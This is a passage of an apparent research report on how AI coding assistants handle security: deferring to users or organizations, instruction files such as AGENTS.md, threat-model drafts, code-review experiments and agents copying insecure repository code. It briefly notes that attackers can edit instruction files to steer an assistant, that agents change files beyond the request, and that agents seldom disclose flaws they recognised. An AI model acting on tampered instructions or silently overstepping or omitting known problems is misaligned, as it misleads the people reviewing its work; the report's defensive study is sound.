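    (FOLDER / file_id).write_bytes(data)
    return "/files/" + file_id
```

> I assumed that this is for an internal tool, that the company login covers both the upload page and the `/files/` links, and that any colleague may read any file. You can check the login by logging out and opening a link. If the file still appears, files can be read without logging in, and `/files/` should go behind the login before launch. If some files are confidential, I can record who uploaded each one and check permission on every download. If people outside the company can open accounts, the upload function will also need limits on file size and type,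 so I'd need to know before launch. The page that serves `/files/` should send files as downloads, so that an uploaded HTML file can't run in a colleague's browser.

On the laptop, this function saves the file on the first attempt, but the owner will find files with names like `9f3c…jpg` and may ask for the original names back. In the employee tool, a developer who reads the note can test the login in a minute and will have to think about the salary list. On the public site, the function blocks path traversal and keeps uploaded programs out of the published folders. But a stranger who opens an account can still read any file whose link they obtain and can fill the disk. If the developer didn't read the note as far as "people outside the company," nothing in the code will prevent either.

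## The case for leaving the decision to the user, the organization or a later review

Under the fourth policy, the assistant writes what the user asked for and leaves the security decision to somebody who may know more about the deployment. This person may be the user, someone in the organization who has already written a rule, or a reviewer who will see the code before it goes live.

### When the risk belongs to the user

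Someone who runs an untested script on their own laptop is risking their own files, and they are entitled to do that. They may also have a good reason to want code without added checks. A teacher might need a four-line function with a path traversal bug to show a class, and a developer might need a demo this afternoon that they will delete tomorrow. Checks they didn't ask for would get in the way of both.

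Official guidance also makes the user responsible. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding* (2026) tells people who have AI write software from plain-language instructions that they remain responsible for directing the work and validating the results. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* says that developers who accept and commit AI-written code are responsible for it.

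But a user can be responsible for a decision without having made it. A user who has never heard of path traversal hasn't chosen to accept the risk. If the assistant doesn't mention the choice, the user gets the model's default, as *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) points out. And the risk is often not the user's to take. If a salary list leaks, for example, the people harmed are colleagues who never spoke to the assistant.

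A user who has doubts may ask, "This is safe, isn't it?" The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that models tend to agree with the user, and that their agreement doesn't prove that code is secure. It recommends neutral questions. Asking "What could a stranger with this link do?" would probably get a more useful answer.

### Rules from people who know the systems

The company's server administrator knows whether the login covers downloads, and the personnel department knows who may read the salary list. If they write this down once, every developer's assistant can use it. The organization would also have to deal with a leak, so it has a better claim to set the rules than a junior developer or an AI company.

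Such rules usually reach an assistant through a *project instruction file*, a text file stored with the code. Common names include `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `.github/copilot-instructions.md`. The coding tool reads the file and gives its contents to the model along with the user's request, so the rules apply even when the user forgets them or never knew them.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a guide to writing instructions for coding assistants (OpenSSF, 2025). The guide is based on expert opinion and published research, and its contributors included people from Microsoft, Google and Red Hat. The announcement, *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* (Balter and Wheeler, 2025), explains that assistants learned from a great deal of insecure code and don't truly understand context, so people who want secure code have to ask for it.

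OpenSSF's guide includes several hundred words of sample instructions telling the assistant to check the format and length of user input, use parameterized queries, keep passwords out of the code and give programs only the access they need. Other instructions cover particular languages, containers, mobile apps and cloud services. OpenSSF advises against telling the model to act as a security expert, because in some experiments this did not help or made the code worse. It suggests instead following up with one prompt to find problems in the answer and another to fix them. The guide cites research in which this kind of prompting cut the density of weaknesses by up to a factor of ten.

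OpenSSF tells readers to copy only the parts that apply to their project, because otherwise the assistant may write unnecessary or incorrect code to guard against "attacks that can't happen." This is good advice, and it fits Farinha's experiments, in which supplied requirements made code more secure but also too strict for some tasks. But to follow it, somebody has to know which attacks can happen. The sample calls for role-based access checks "where appropriate", which doesn't settle the hard question about the salary list.

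An organization can fill the gap with facts about its own systems. For the employee tool, the instruction file might read:

```
This repository is the staff portal. It runs on a company server.
- The company login does not cover links under /files/.
- Save uploads with store_private(name, data, readers). It chooses a safe
  file name and returns a link that only the listed readers can open.
- Some uploads contain salaries. Never assume that all staff may read them.
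- The security team must approve every change in the uploads folder.
```

These lines would help the assistant with the upload function more than a page of general advice would, because they specify where the trust boundary is and which function to use there.

Attackers can also target the instruction file. OWASP points out that anyone who can edit it can influence all the code the assistant writes afterwards. An attacker might add a line in a proposed change to the project, or an agent might edit the file on its own. OWASP wants teams to review changes to instruction files as strictly as changes to their build and release systems, and to look for existing instructions that weaken security. Deferring to the file makes sense only if the organization controls who can change it.

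Many organizations have yet to write such rules. Bappy and colleagues found engineers inventing their own practices without formal guidance from their employers. One engineer wrote a configuration file for Gemini before starting the task, but the file covered code style and error handling. Another took away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended.

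### How much oversight governments ask for

Under the Canadian guidance, issued on October 26, 2026, organizations should match oversight to the risk of the code. A prototype or internal tool that uses no sensitive data needs less oversight than code that supports critical infrastructure or a login system that handles secrets or personal information. As the risk rises, the organization should require more review, testing and approvals. It should also weigh the expected benefits against the risks before work starts.

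A team could easily put code like the upload function in the wrong category. The function looks like a small internal tool, so a manager might approve it with little review. The salary list makes it sensitive, but the manager will know about the list only if somebody thinks to mention it.

The French and German cybersecurity agencies give similar advice. In a passage that OpenSSF quotes, they say developers should review and understand the code an assistant generates. They also recommend that businesses prohibit uncontrolled access to cloud-based assistants for software development. Britain's NCSC puts more of the burden on the tools by calling for models that write hardened code by default. An organization could reasonably want both, since better defaults would leave its reviewers with less to catch.

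### Threat models that the team can edit

Few teams have a written threat model to put in an instruction file, but some products now draft one. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes an agent, released in 2026, that looks for vulnerabilities in a team's code. The agent first analyzes the repository and writes a threat model covering what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. It then uses the threat model to search for flaws and rank them by likely impact, tests some in an isolated environment, and proposes fixes.

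The team can correct the agent's draft threat model. If the draft says that only staff can reach the upload page, but the company has just opened it to job applicants, someone can change that sentence, and later scans will use the new version. When a team changes the severity of a finding, the agent can use that feedback to refine the threat model. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* recommends editing the threat model first whenever the findings miss what the team cares about. Some users paste it into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, discuss it there, and copy the improved version back.

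Drafting a threat model for people to correct is a promising way for the assistant to defer, because correcting a draft is much less work than starting from nothing. The draft also lasts longer than a note about assumptions in a chat, and people still make the final decision. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the agent proposes patches for human review and never changes the code by itself.

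There is little evidence on how well the drafts work. OpenAI reports that false positives fell by more than half during the private beta, and findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90%. These figures reflect every improvement made during the beta, so they don't show how much the threat model contributed. They also don't show how many teams edited it. In the 30 days before the announcement, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, which people still have to deal with. If nobody reads the draft, it remains the machine's guess, even though it may look official.

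### What reviewers notice

A later reviewer has an advantage over the assistant because they can see the finished application, including the page that serves the files and the web server's settings. Risse and colleagues found that a function's own code wasn't enough to establish a vulnerability, which is a good argument for waiting until the rest of the application exists. But waiting works only if reviewers notice the problem.

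*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 146 participants, most of them professional developers. Each reviewed about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations, without being told that the study was about security. Eighty of them received code with a well-known flaw called SQL injection, which let an attacker insert commands into a database query. The other 66 received code that an employee could exploit because it accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense.

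In the first review, 52 of the 80 found the SQL injection, but only 14 of the 66 found the flaw with the negative number. The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let them look again. Another 13 found the SQL injection and seven more found the other flaw, but 60 people never found theirs. Many of those who succeeded on the second try said they had needed a reminder to think about security.

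A year later, in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave the reminder at the start. They asked 150 participants to review 160 lines of Java that registered users on a web site. The code had two flaws. It logged the user's email address and unencrypted password when a database query failed, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break quickly. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four sets of instructions.

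| Instructions to the reviewer | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 22-item checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, with a 7-item checklist written for this code (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction made a large difference, but the checklists added no measurable effect, even though both checklists included items about the two flaws. Some participants said they lacked the knowledge to use the checklist. One had looked at MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice.

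The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, so reviewers at work might do better. But an instruction may become less effective when the same people see it every day. Even with the instruction, 54% of participants missed the logged password. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that several people may have to inspect code before one finds a vulnerability, which makes review labor-intensive. If two instructed reviewers worked independently, at least one of them would find the logged password about 71% of the time (1 − 0.54²). The gain would probably be smaller, because reviewers tend to miss the same things.

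### Reviewing code that AI wrote

These experiments used code written by people. Bappy and colleagues watched 14 engineers use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only two noticed a security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw that the code for updating a profile took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other repaired an upload function that mixed up files when several people used it at once, then asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained. Gemini identified a denial-of-service risk that he hadn't thought of.

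The engineers were checking code they had just requested, which is a weaker test than an independent review. They had also just talked about security in an interview, which should have helped them. One said he was satisfied with the code for the study but wouldn't have been in his actual job.

Reviewers seem more careful when they can see that a change concerns security. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents wrote between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Maintainers took longer to review the 1,293 that concerned security than the rest, and accepted a smaller share of them.

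Part of the difference in acceptance comes from the mix of agents. OpenAI Codex wrote most of the ordinary pull requests but relatively few of the security ones, and maintainers accepted about 86% of its work in both groups. They accepted 73.6% of Claude Code's ordinary changes and 58.6% of its security changes, but accepted Cursor's security changes slightly more often than its ordinary ones. Siddiq and colleagues identified security changes from their titles and descriptions, so a pull request called "Add file upload" might not have counted as a security change, and its reviewer might not have thought about security either.

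Reviewers also have more to catch when agents write the code. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, commits written entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone. A scanner detected these vulnerabilities, so some may be harmless in context, and people may give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves. The agents also rarely signaled uncertainty, which leaves reviewers with few clues about where to look.

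OWASP warns that agents often change files unrelated to the request, and that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss the rest. It calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding, though it gives no figures. It recommends reading every changed file, and it doesn't accept tests written by the agent that wrote the code as independent evidence that the code is secure.

A model can do some of the reviewing. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 programs proved vulnerable with Z3, an automated theorem prover, and asked the model that had written each one to review its security. The models recognized 70 as vulnerable. Like the human reviewers, they evidently knew more about security than they had applied without being asked. But all the programs were vulnerable, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 89, and the result doesn't measure false alarms.

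This supports a separate review step, but nobody has to wait for one, because the assistant can review its own code before it replies, as OpenSSF suggests. However, the assistant can't supply the fact that the upload page is about to open to job applicants. A human reviewer who knows the company is much more useful for that.

### When everyone leaves it to someone else

The most serious objection to deferring is that each party may assume another has already decided. With a salary list, for example, the developer assumes the assistant wrote safe code, the assistant leaves permissions to the reviewer, and the reviewer assumes the developer has talked to the personnel department, so nobody asks who may read the list.

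Participants in the 2022 experiment made assumptions like these. Three of the reviewers who had received no security instructions said that finding the MD5 problem wasn't their responsibility. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." A participant who had been told to look for security problems still missed the MD5 problem because they expected that another part of the software could configure the algorithm. Braz and colleagues suggest that reviewers may also wrongly assume that a change's author has already considered security.

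Defenders of the policy can answer that a written rule or a named reviewer prevents this. The rule in the instruction file settles the question before anyone writes code. For questions that the rules don't cover, a GitHub project can list the people responsible for particular files in a `CODEOWNERS` file and block changes to those files until one of them approves. OWASP recommends this for sensitive files such as deployment scripts and instruction files. It also wants every AI-written change to have a human owner and a record of who approved it and which model wrote it.

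Leaving the decision to a later review is a good answer for organizations that do such reviews. It ensures that somebody looks, but not that they look for the right thing. Since one sentence about security helped reviewers so much in the experiment, the request for approval should include the open question instead of just asking for a review.

Many users have no rules to follow and nobody to review their code, such as a student building a club's web site, a shop owner making an order form, or a developer maintaining a project alone. Employees of a company that has adopted AI tools without writing any rules may be in the same position. The Canadian guidance notes that AI lets people with little programming experience build software, but that making it secure still takes expertise. These users may deploy the four-line function exactly as the assistant wrote it. That can be fine if the user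 is the only person at risk. Otherwise, the assistant has nobody to defer to and should follow one of the other policies.

### A function with one decision left open

Suppose the request comes from a developer of the staff portal, and the assistant has read the instruction file shown earlier. It can write very little code, because the administrator's function does most of the work:

```python
from portal.storage import store_private

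def save_upload(name, data, *, readers):
    return store_private(name, data, readers)
```

> This uses `store_private()`, as your project's instructions require. I haven't decided who may read the files. Every page that calls this function has to list the readers, or the call will fail. If the personnel department will use it for salary files, I suggest agreeing on the list with them. Your instructions also require the security team's approval, so I'd put these questions at the top of the pull request: "Who should be able to read these files? Do we need limits on file size and type?"

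The assistant has left the choice of readers to people who know the company, but the code won't run until someone chooses. A developer in a hurry could still list the whole staff, but the security team would then see that choice in the pull request, next to a question about it.

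## Can the assistant find the threat model in the code base?

The assistant in the staff portal example had an instruction file. Many projects have none, but the assistant may find the same information in their code. If every other page in the portal calls a function that checks who may read a file, the new upload page should probably call it too, and the assistant doesn't need to ask. Existing code that enforces a security rule is a *safeguard*.

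### How often the answer is there

In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the necessary information a project contains. They built CASE-Bench, a set of 145 programming tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. For each task, they took the last version of the project before the fix and cut out the flawed code, typically about ten lines. They then described what the missing part should do, without mentioning any attack or defense, and had models write it.

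Each task comes with functional tests and a working exploit. Code counts as secure only if it passes all the tests and the exploit fails. The researchers checked that code can't pass the tests by refusing every request.

Two experts also examined each task to determine where a programmer could learn the security rule that the missing code had to enforce.

| Where the rule could be found | Tasks |
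|---|---|
| In the request and the file being edited | 38 (26%) |
| In other code in the project | 99 (68%) |
| In neither | 8 (6%) |

An assistant that reads only the request and the file it is editing would not see the rule in about three quarters of these tasks. If it searched the whole project well, it could find the rule in 94% of them and would rarely need to ask.

That figure is probably too optimistic for requests like the upload function. The tasks come from established projects, and the experts knew how the developers had fixed each flaw. Only 25 tasks concern access control. Most of the others concern memory errors or injection attacks, where the right answer depends less on who uses the program.

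One of the memory-safety tasks shows how simple the search can be. The GIF reader in libjpeg-turbo, an image library, divided by zero when an image had a width of zero. The library's other image readers already rejected such images. When GPT-5.4 received the check from one of these readers, it copied the check and wrote secure code in every run. When it instead received parts of the project without such a check, its code worked but the exploit succeeded every time.

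Rules about who may do what can be harder to piece together. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a bookstore application whose README says that publishers can view their own books but doesn't define "own". The code defines the term by recording the publisher's username as the book's owner. A comment elsewhere adds an exception that lets a publisher called Dante see one of William's books.

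The tool Reparo uses language models to turn evidence from a repository, such as code, comments and documentation, into formal access rules. Different models then write test requests from the same evidence, each with the decision they expect. Across 12 repositories, the rules gave the expected decision in 91.9% of tests when the tool used code, comments and documentation, but in only 63.8% when it used code alone. An assistant that searches the code and skips the README may therefore miss a lot of relevant information. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, because using code and comments without documentation gave only 47.7%, which is worse than code alone.

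Agreement between the models also doesn't prove that the rules are what the owners want, since both sets of models could misread the same comment. The researchers reviewed 390 tests by hand and found 91.5% to 96.9% correct, depending on the policy language. The process takes about five minutes and costs $0.55 to $1.57 per repository. Running it for every small request would be slow, but a team could run it once cheaply and keep the result.

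An agent can try to recover more than access rules. Like Codex Security, the agent in *Code-Augur* (2026) writes a threat model before it looks for vulnerabilities. It uses the project's code, documentation and build configuration. For Little CMS, a color management library, it listed the contents of color profiles as attacker-controlled.

### What agents look for

The information is often in the code base, but the three agents that Yu and colleagues tested usually didn't find it. Each agent attempted every task three times. The agents could read and run the whole project but edit only the missing part.

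| Agent and model | Runs that saw the safeguard | Code that worked | Code that worked and was secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 27% | 71.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36% | 74.0% | 18.4% |

The agents read plenty of code, between 127,000 and 204,000 tokens per run on average. (A token is a word or part of a word.) But they named something functional, such as a file format, in 71% of their searches, and a security concept in only 9%. Counting every search with a security purpose, whatever its wording, raised the security share to 13%.

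The agent produced secure code in 34.5% of runs in which it saw and used the safeguard, compared with 12.7% of runs in which it never saw the safeguard. This doesn't prove that the safeguard made the difference, because tasks with an easily found safeguard may be easier in other ways. Better evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which removing one kind of safeguard from the relevant code given to models lowered the share of secure answers by 3.9 to 8.1 percentage points. On access-control tasks, removing the code that defined the policy lowered it by 11.3 points.

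An assistant that finds the right code can still write insecure code. Six models wrote secure code 12.6% of the time when they saw only the file they were editing, and 24.8% of the time when they were given exactly the safeguards and connecting code that the experts had marked.

A general reminder about security helped much less. Adding one to the prompt raised the share of secure code from 12.6% to 13.9% and lowered the share of working code from 56.9% to 55.1%, partly because some programs began to reject harmless input. A reminder may lead a model to add a check, but it doesn't specify which permission the project uses.

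### Safeguards that agents see and don't use

In 41% of the runs where the agent saw a safeguard, it didn't use it. Only 15.8% of the runs where it saw a safeguard but didn't use it produced secure code, hardly more than the runs where it never saw one. Yu and colleagues didn't establish why the agent left safeguards unused, but their results suggest several possible reasons.

In about a fifth of cases, agents saw the safeguard only after they had begun to edit the missing part. Seeing the safeguard late can't account for the whole 41%, and an agent can always go back and change its code.

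The amount of code also matters. When the researchers moved a safeguard to the middle of a 4,000-token context, the share of secure answers fell by 0.6 points. In a 64,000-token context, it fell by 5.9 points. The agents read far more than 64,000 tokens over a run. *ContextBench* (2026), a study of how coding agents gather information, found that every agent it tested did not use a considerable part of what it had retrieved in its final change.

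Models also seem to recognize safeguards partly by name. Giving a safeguard a neutral name throughout the project lowered the share of secure answers by 3.1 percentage points, and by 4.6 points on web tasks. An agent that notices `check_permission` might miss the same function if it were named `step_two`.

Finally, a project may contain a bad example alongside the good one. Adding one piece of similar but insecure code raised the share of working but exploitable answers by 6.3 percentage points, even though the safeguard was still there, compared with 0.6 points for irrelevant code of the same length. On tasks where such an example existed, the agents came across it in 43% to 51% of runs.

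The most likely explanation for the 41% is that the agents were reading for another purpose. An agent that opens a file to learn how a form works can ignore the permission check, because the form works without it. If this explanation is right, asking the agent to list the checks that apply to the operation before it starts editing should help. Yu and colleagues suggest something similar but haven't tested it.

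### A clinician locked out of a patient's record

One task comes from OpenEMR, an open-source system for managing medical practices. Before the fix, anyone with a login could amend a patient's record. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.3 out of 10 (*CVE-2022-2732*, 2022).

The page should have required a permission called `amendment`. The models could see that requirement only in another page, `demographics.php`, where it controlled access to a small panel. The file being edited contained a misleading check for a different permission, used only to decide whether the form was read-only. Two neighboring pages that listed and printed amendments had no permission check.

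Six models each wrote the missing code three times for every selection of context, which gives 18 programs per row.

| What the model received besides the request | Secure programs out of 18 |
|---|---|
| The file being edited | 0 |
| That file, retrieved code and general security advice | 1 |
| That file and the code that Claude Code selected | 3 |
| That file and the path from the web form to the database, with the checks along it | 6 |
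| That file, the correct safeguard and the code connecting it to the attack | 12 |

The general advice led to two kinds of mistake. Some programs checked only that the user had logged in, which didn't stop the attacker, who had a login. Others required administrator rights, which stopped the attacker but also shut out the clinician whose job was to amend the record. Either rule is defensible as good practice, and only the project's own code showed that both were wrong.

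Claude Code selected `demographics.php` but ranked the unprotected neighboring pages first. Even when shown the correct safeguard, the models wrote four programs that checked the permission only after processing the request.

The method in the fourth row searches for security information more directly. It works roughly as follows:

1. It finds where values from users enter the missing code, and which sensitive operations, such as a database write, come after it.
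2. It traces the paths between them through nearby functions and collects the conditions that decide whether a request may proceed.
3. For a web application, it also links the page to the forms that call it.
4. It gives the model the shortest paths first, each with its checks at the top.

Across all 25 access-control tasks, this raised the share of secure code from 2.0% to 9.3%, but more than nine in ten programs still failed.

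Agents do far better when someone tells them what is wrong. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, gave agents descriptions of 46 access-control flaws in six applications, including OpenEMR, and explained how an attacker could exploit each one. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 79.0% of them, and Codex with GPT-5.5 fixed 76.8%. These results suggest that agents can recover many of a project's rules once they know they need one. The gap between the two studies doesn't measure how much the descriptions helped, because these models are newer and the tasks are different.

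Access to the whole project helped here too. Outside Claude Code, Opus 4.8 fixed 56.5% of the flaws when it received only the files that the official fix had changed, and 75.4% when it could request any file.

The most common fault in the failed repairs was a wrong policy, and some of these repairs shut out legitimate users. People make this mistake too. In March 2023, OpenEMR's maintainers tried to restrict access to prescriptions but entered the permission's name, `prescriptions`, where the system expected its code, `rx`. Their patch blocked the attack but failed the researchers' test of legitimate use, and they corrected it two months later.

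### When the existing code is a bad example

Searching the project more thoroughly assumes that the project's code is worth following. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested what happens when it isn't by giving agents the same task in two versions of a repository. Similar code elsewhere in the repository handled the danger correctly in one version but not in the other.

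The researchers made 20 such pairs from real C and C++ projects. In one, from the smart card software OpenSC, the agent had to write code that builds a file path, and a neighboring file already did much the same. GPT-5.6 Sol checked that the path would fit in memory when the neighboring file did. When the researchers removed that check from the neighboring file, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out of its own code, and the exploit worked.

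Across all 20 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time with good examples and 42% with bad ones. All five models did worse with bad examples, by 25 to 49 percentage points (35.4 on average). They included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so newer models have this weakness too.

The effect was much smaller in a second experiment with 96 tasks, in which agents wrote a new web application beside existing ones that they didn't need to read. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4, compared with a repository that had no other applications. Flaws in the existing applications had little effect if they were of a kind that couldn't occur in the new one.

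The researchers chose tasks for which similar code existed and edited that code to be clearly good or clearly bad. Because the tasks stayed the same, there is strong evidence that the existing code caused the 35-point gap. The gap measures how strongly an example close to the task can influence an agent, but it doesn't show how often ordinary projects mislead agents.

Asking agents to follow the repository's structure and style, which looks harmless in an instruction file, widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them not to copy bugs, or reminding them about security in general, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. When given the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 42% to 68% with bad examples and reached 100% with good ones.

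That is a much better result for a reminder than the 1.3 points in CASE-Bench. The newer models may be part of the reason. Yu and colleagues also tested their reminder on models that saw a single file and answered once, whereas these agents could explore the project and run the code. When an agent can look things up, a reminder may lead it to search for useful information.

The agents often had the information they needed to avoid the mistake. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, in 76.5% of cases they cited similarly flawed code elsewhere. These after-the-fact explanations are weak evidence on their own, but they are consistent with the experiment. The agents rarely told the user any of this unprompted. Opus 5.5 mentioned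 the flaw in 11.8% of its closing messages about vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

For the staff portal, the assistant shouldn't use an older upload page as a template until it has checked that page for flaws. If the older page saves files in a published folder, the assistant should use a safer method and tell the user about the problem.

### What the code can't show

Even a perfect search can fail because an access-control flaw, as Liu and colleagues define it, depends on what the application's owners intend as well as on what the code does. For any request *q*, let *P*(*q*) be the decision the owners intend, either "allow" or "deny", and let *P*<sub>impl</sub>(*q*) be the decision the code makes. The application has a flaw if, for at least one request, *P*(*q*) is "deny" and *P*<sub>impl</sub>(*q*) is "allow". A good repair blocks the reported attack without newly denying anything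 the owners want to allow.

An assistant can read and test *P*<sub>impl</sub>, but it usually has to infer *P* because few projects write it down. Suppose every employee can open every file in the staff portal. The company may have wanted that, or a developer may have forgotten a check, and the code would look the same in both cases. When its sources conflict, Reparo gives priority to what the code does. That is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it can mean treating a forgotten check as intended policy.

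Repositories also contain limited information about deployment. Mostofa and colleagues searched 228 repositories for signs of it, such as a cloud provider's settings or files for packaging the program to run on a server, and found some in 166. All 228 used a specialized language for access rules, so typical projects may well contain fewer such signs. And a file showing that a program runs on Amazon's cloud doesn't establish whether strangers can reach the program.

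For the upload function, the assistant might find some of what it needs.

| What the assistant needs to know | What the repository might show | What the repository can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the upload page | A login check on the neighboring pages | Whether the company will open the page to job applicants next month |
| Who may read each file | A permission function that other download pages call | Whether somebody will upload the salary list |
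| Whether the server runs uploaded files | A web server configuration file | Whether the live server uses that file |

Data sensitivity can be especially hard to infer. A database column called `salary` is a strong clue, but an upload folder can contain whatever people put in it. Plans and the team's review priorities are usually missing too, unless somebody has recorded them in the project. OpenAI recommends including review priorities in a Codex Security threat model.

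The assistant can therefore ask fewer questions by reading the repository first. In the staff portal, it could find `store_private()` by looking at the other pages, even without an instruction file, and would then only need to ask about the list of readers.

In a new project, the assistant has nothing to search and must guess the threat model from the request alone. Later agents can copy a wrong guess. If the first upload function saves files where anyone can open them, the next agent may do the same, and the one after that will have two examples to follow. Sun and colleagues found that five neighboring applications influenced an agent more than one did, for better and for worse.

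## Can users answer questions about security?

The assistant can't tell from the staff portal's code whether somebody will upload the salary list, so it has to ask. Asking helps only if the user knows the answer. A developer can usually say what an upload page is for, but may not know whether the company login protects the links the page returns.

### What makes a question answerable

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) investigated which questions users can answer. They used GPT-5 to rewrite 500 GitHub issues, which are bug reports and change requests for open-source projects, with some information removed, such as the error message or software version. In a sample of 700 rewritten issues, a coding agent running on Seed OSS 36B, an openly available model, solved 43.8% of the tasks with the original text and 23.7% with the rewritten text.

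GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano then wrote clarifying questions about the shortened issues. A question counted as answerable if the original issue contained the answer but the shortened one didn't. The researchers compared the wording of answerable and unanswerable questions and found four patterns.

| What to ask for | Answerable example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the user can share | The error trace from a crash | The order in which internal components run |
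| A precise value | The Python version in use | The best version to use |
| The smallest useful piece | A ten-line script that shows the problem | A description of the whole architecture |
| Something the user can do or see | The output of a test command | What would happen if the user restructured the code |

The user can look up, copy or run everything in the middle column. The questions in the right column require an explanation of how the program works internally or an engineer's judgment. The differences were statistically significant but small, so the user may still be unable to answer a question that fits these patterns.

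The researchers used these results to train CLARITI, a question-asking model based on the small Qwen3 8B. They rewarded it for asking answerable questions that were specific to the issue, didn't request information already given, and covered the kinds of information most closely linked to success. They then tested it on 250 shortened issues, with Seed OSS 36B still writing the code.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per issue | Share of questions that were answerable |
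|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Its questions were no more likely to be answerable than GPT-5's, and nearly two in three were not. The gain seems to come from choosing better topics, since 26% of its questions were about the error itself, compared with 10% of GPT-5's.

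When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerability, success fell to 24.4%. They conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent by filling its context with useless material. The table gives some reason to doubt this, because GPT-5 nano's questions raised success to 29.6% even though they were answerable about as rarely as those of CLARITI without the reward (34% in both cases). GPT-5 nano asked about twice as many questions, so the agent probably got more useful answers, and the useless ones evidently didn't cancel the benefit.

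The "user" was a simulation that answered from the original issue. A real person may know much more than they wrote in a bug report, or may have forgotten some of it. The researchers sorted missing information into six kinds: errors, expected behavior, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the problem, and versions or environment. None of these covers who can reach the software or how sensitive its data is. The question "Who will be able to open this page?" would count as unanswerable under their definition if the original issue didn't mention it, although many users could answer it immediately.

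### What programmers know about storing passwords

Experiments with programmers give a better idea of what people know about security. Alena Naiakshina and her colleagues ran several in which participants wrote the registration page for a web site. A well-built site stores only a *hash* of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords. The researchers asked half of the participants to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the others.

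*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) reports on a study of 40 computer science students. Of the 20 who were told nothing about security, only two tried to protect the passwords, and both gave up. Of the 28 students who submitted insecure code, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer.

To check this claim, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had lost its developer (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). They hired 43 freelancers to finish a photo-sharing site and excluded one from the main analysis because he suspected it was a study. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with 80 freelancers, who were free to use AI assistants (*The AI tool can't make it any worse*, 2026). Most of those who used one used ChatGPT. The table counts first submissions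 that used any kind of hash.

| Participants | Security not mentioned | Asked to store passwords securely |
|---|---|---|
| Students (2018) | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers (2019) | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers with access to AI assistants (2026) | 6 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

This standard is easy to meet. Of the 13 freelancers who met it in the 2019 study, five used MD5, the weak algorithm that many code reviewers overlooked. Even so, one sentence about security made a large difference in every group. The freelancers thought they were working for a real company with real customers, but without that sentence they did only slightly better than the students, and the difference could be chance. They knew this about the deployment but didn't conclude that the passwords needed protection.

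Using an AI assistant in 2024 didn't lead most freelancers to store passwords securely unless they were told to. Yardim and colleagues told a randomly chosen group of 20 freelancers to use an assistant, without mentioning security, and two hashed the passwords. In the group told both to use an assistant and to store passwords securely, 14 of 20 did. A current assistant shouldn't need to ask about this, because no ordinary login page has a reason to keep readable passwords. The experiments are useful here as evidence of how users would answer an assistant's technical questions.

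Many of the answers would have been wrong. Eight of the freelancers in the 2019 study used Base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters that anyone can easily reverse. One told the researchers, "It is very tough to decrypt." Another said he had used a hashing algorithm when he had used encryption, which anyone with the key can undo. If an assistant had asked him whether the site hashed its passwords, he would presumably have said yes. In the 2024 experiment, three people declined to revise their Base64 solutions because they were confident the passwords were "encrypted".

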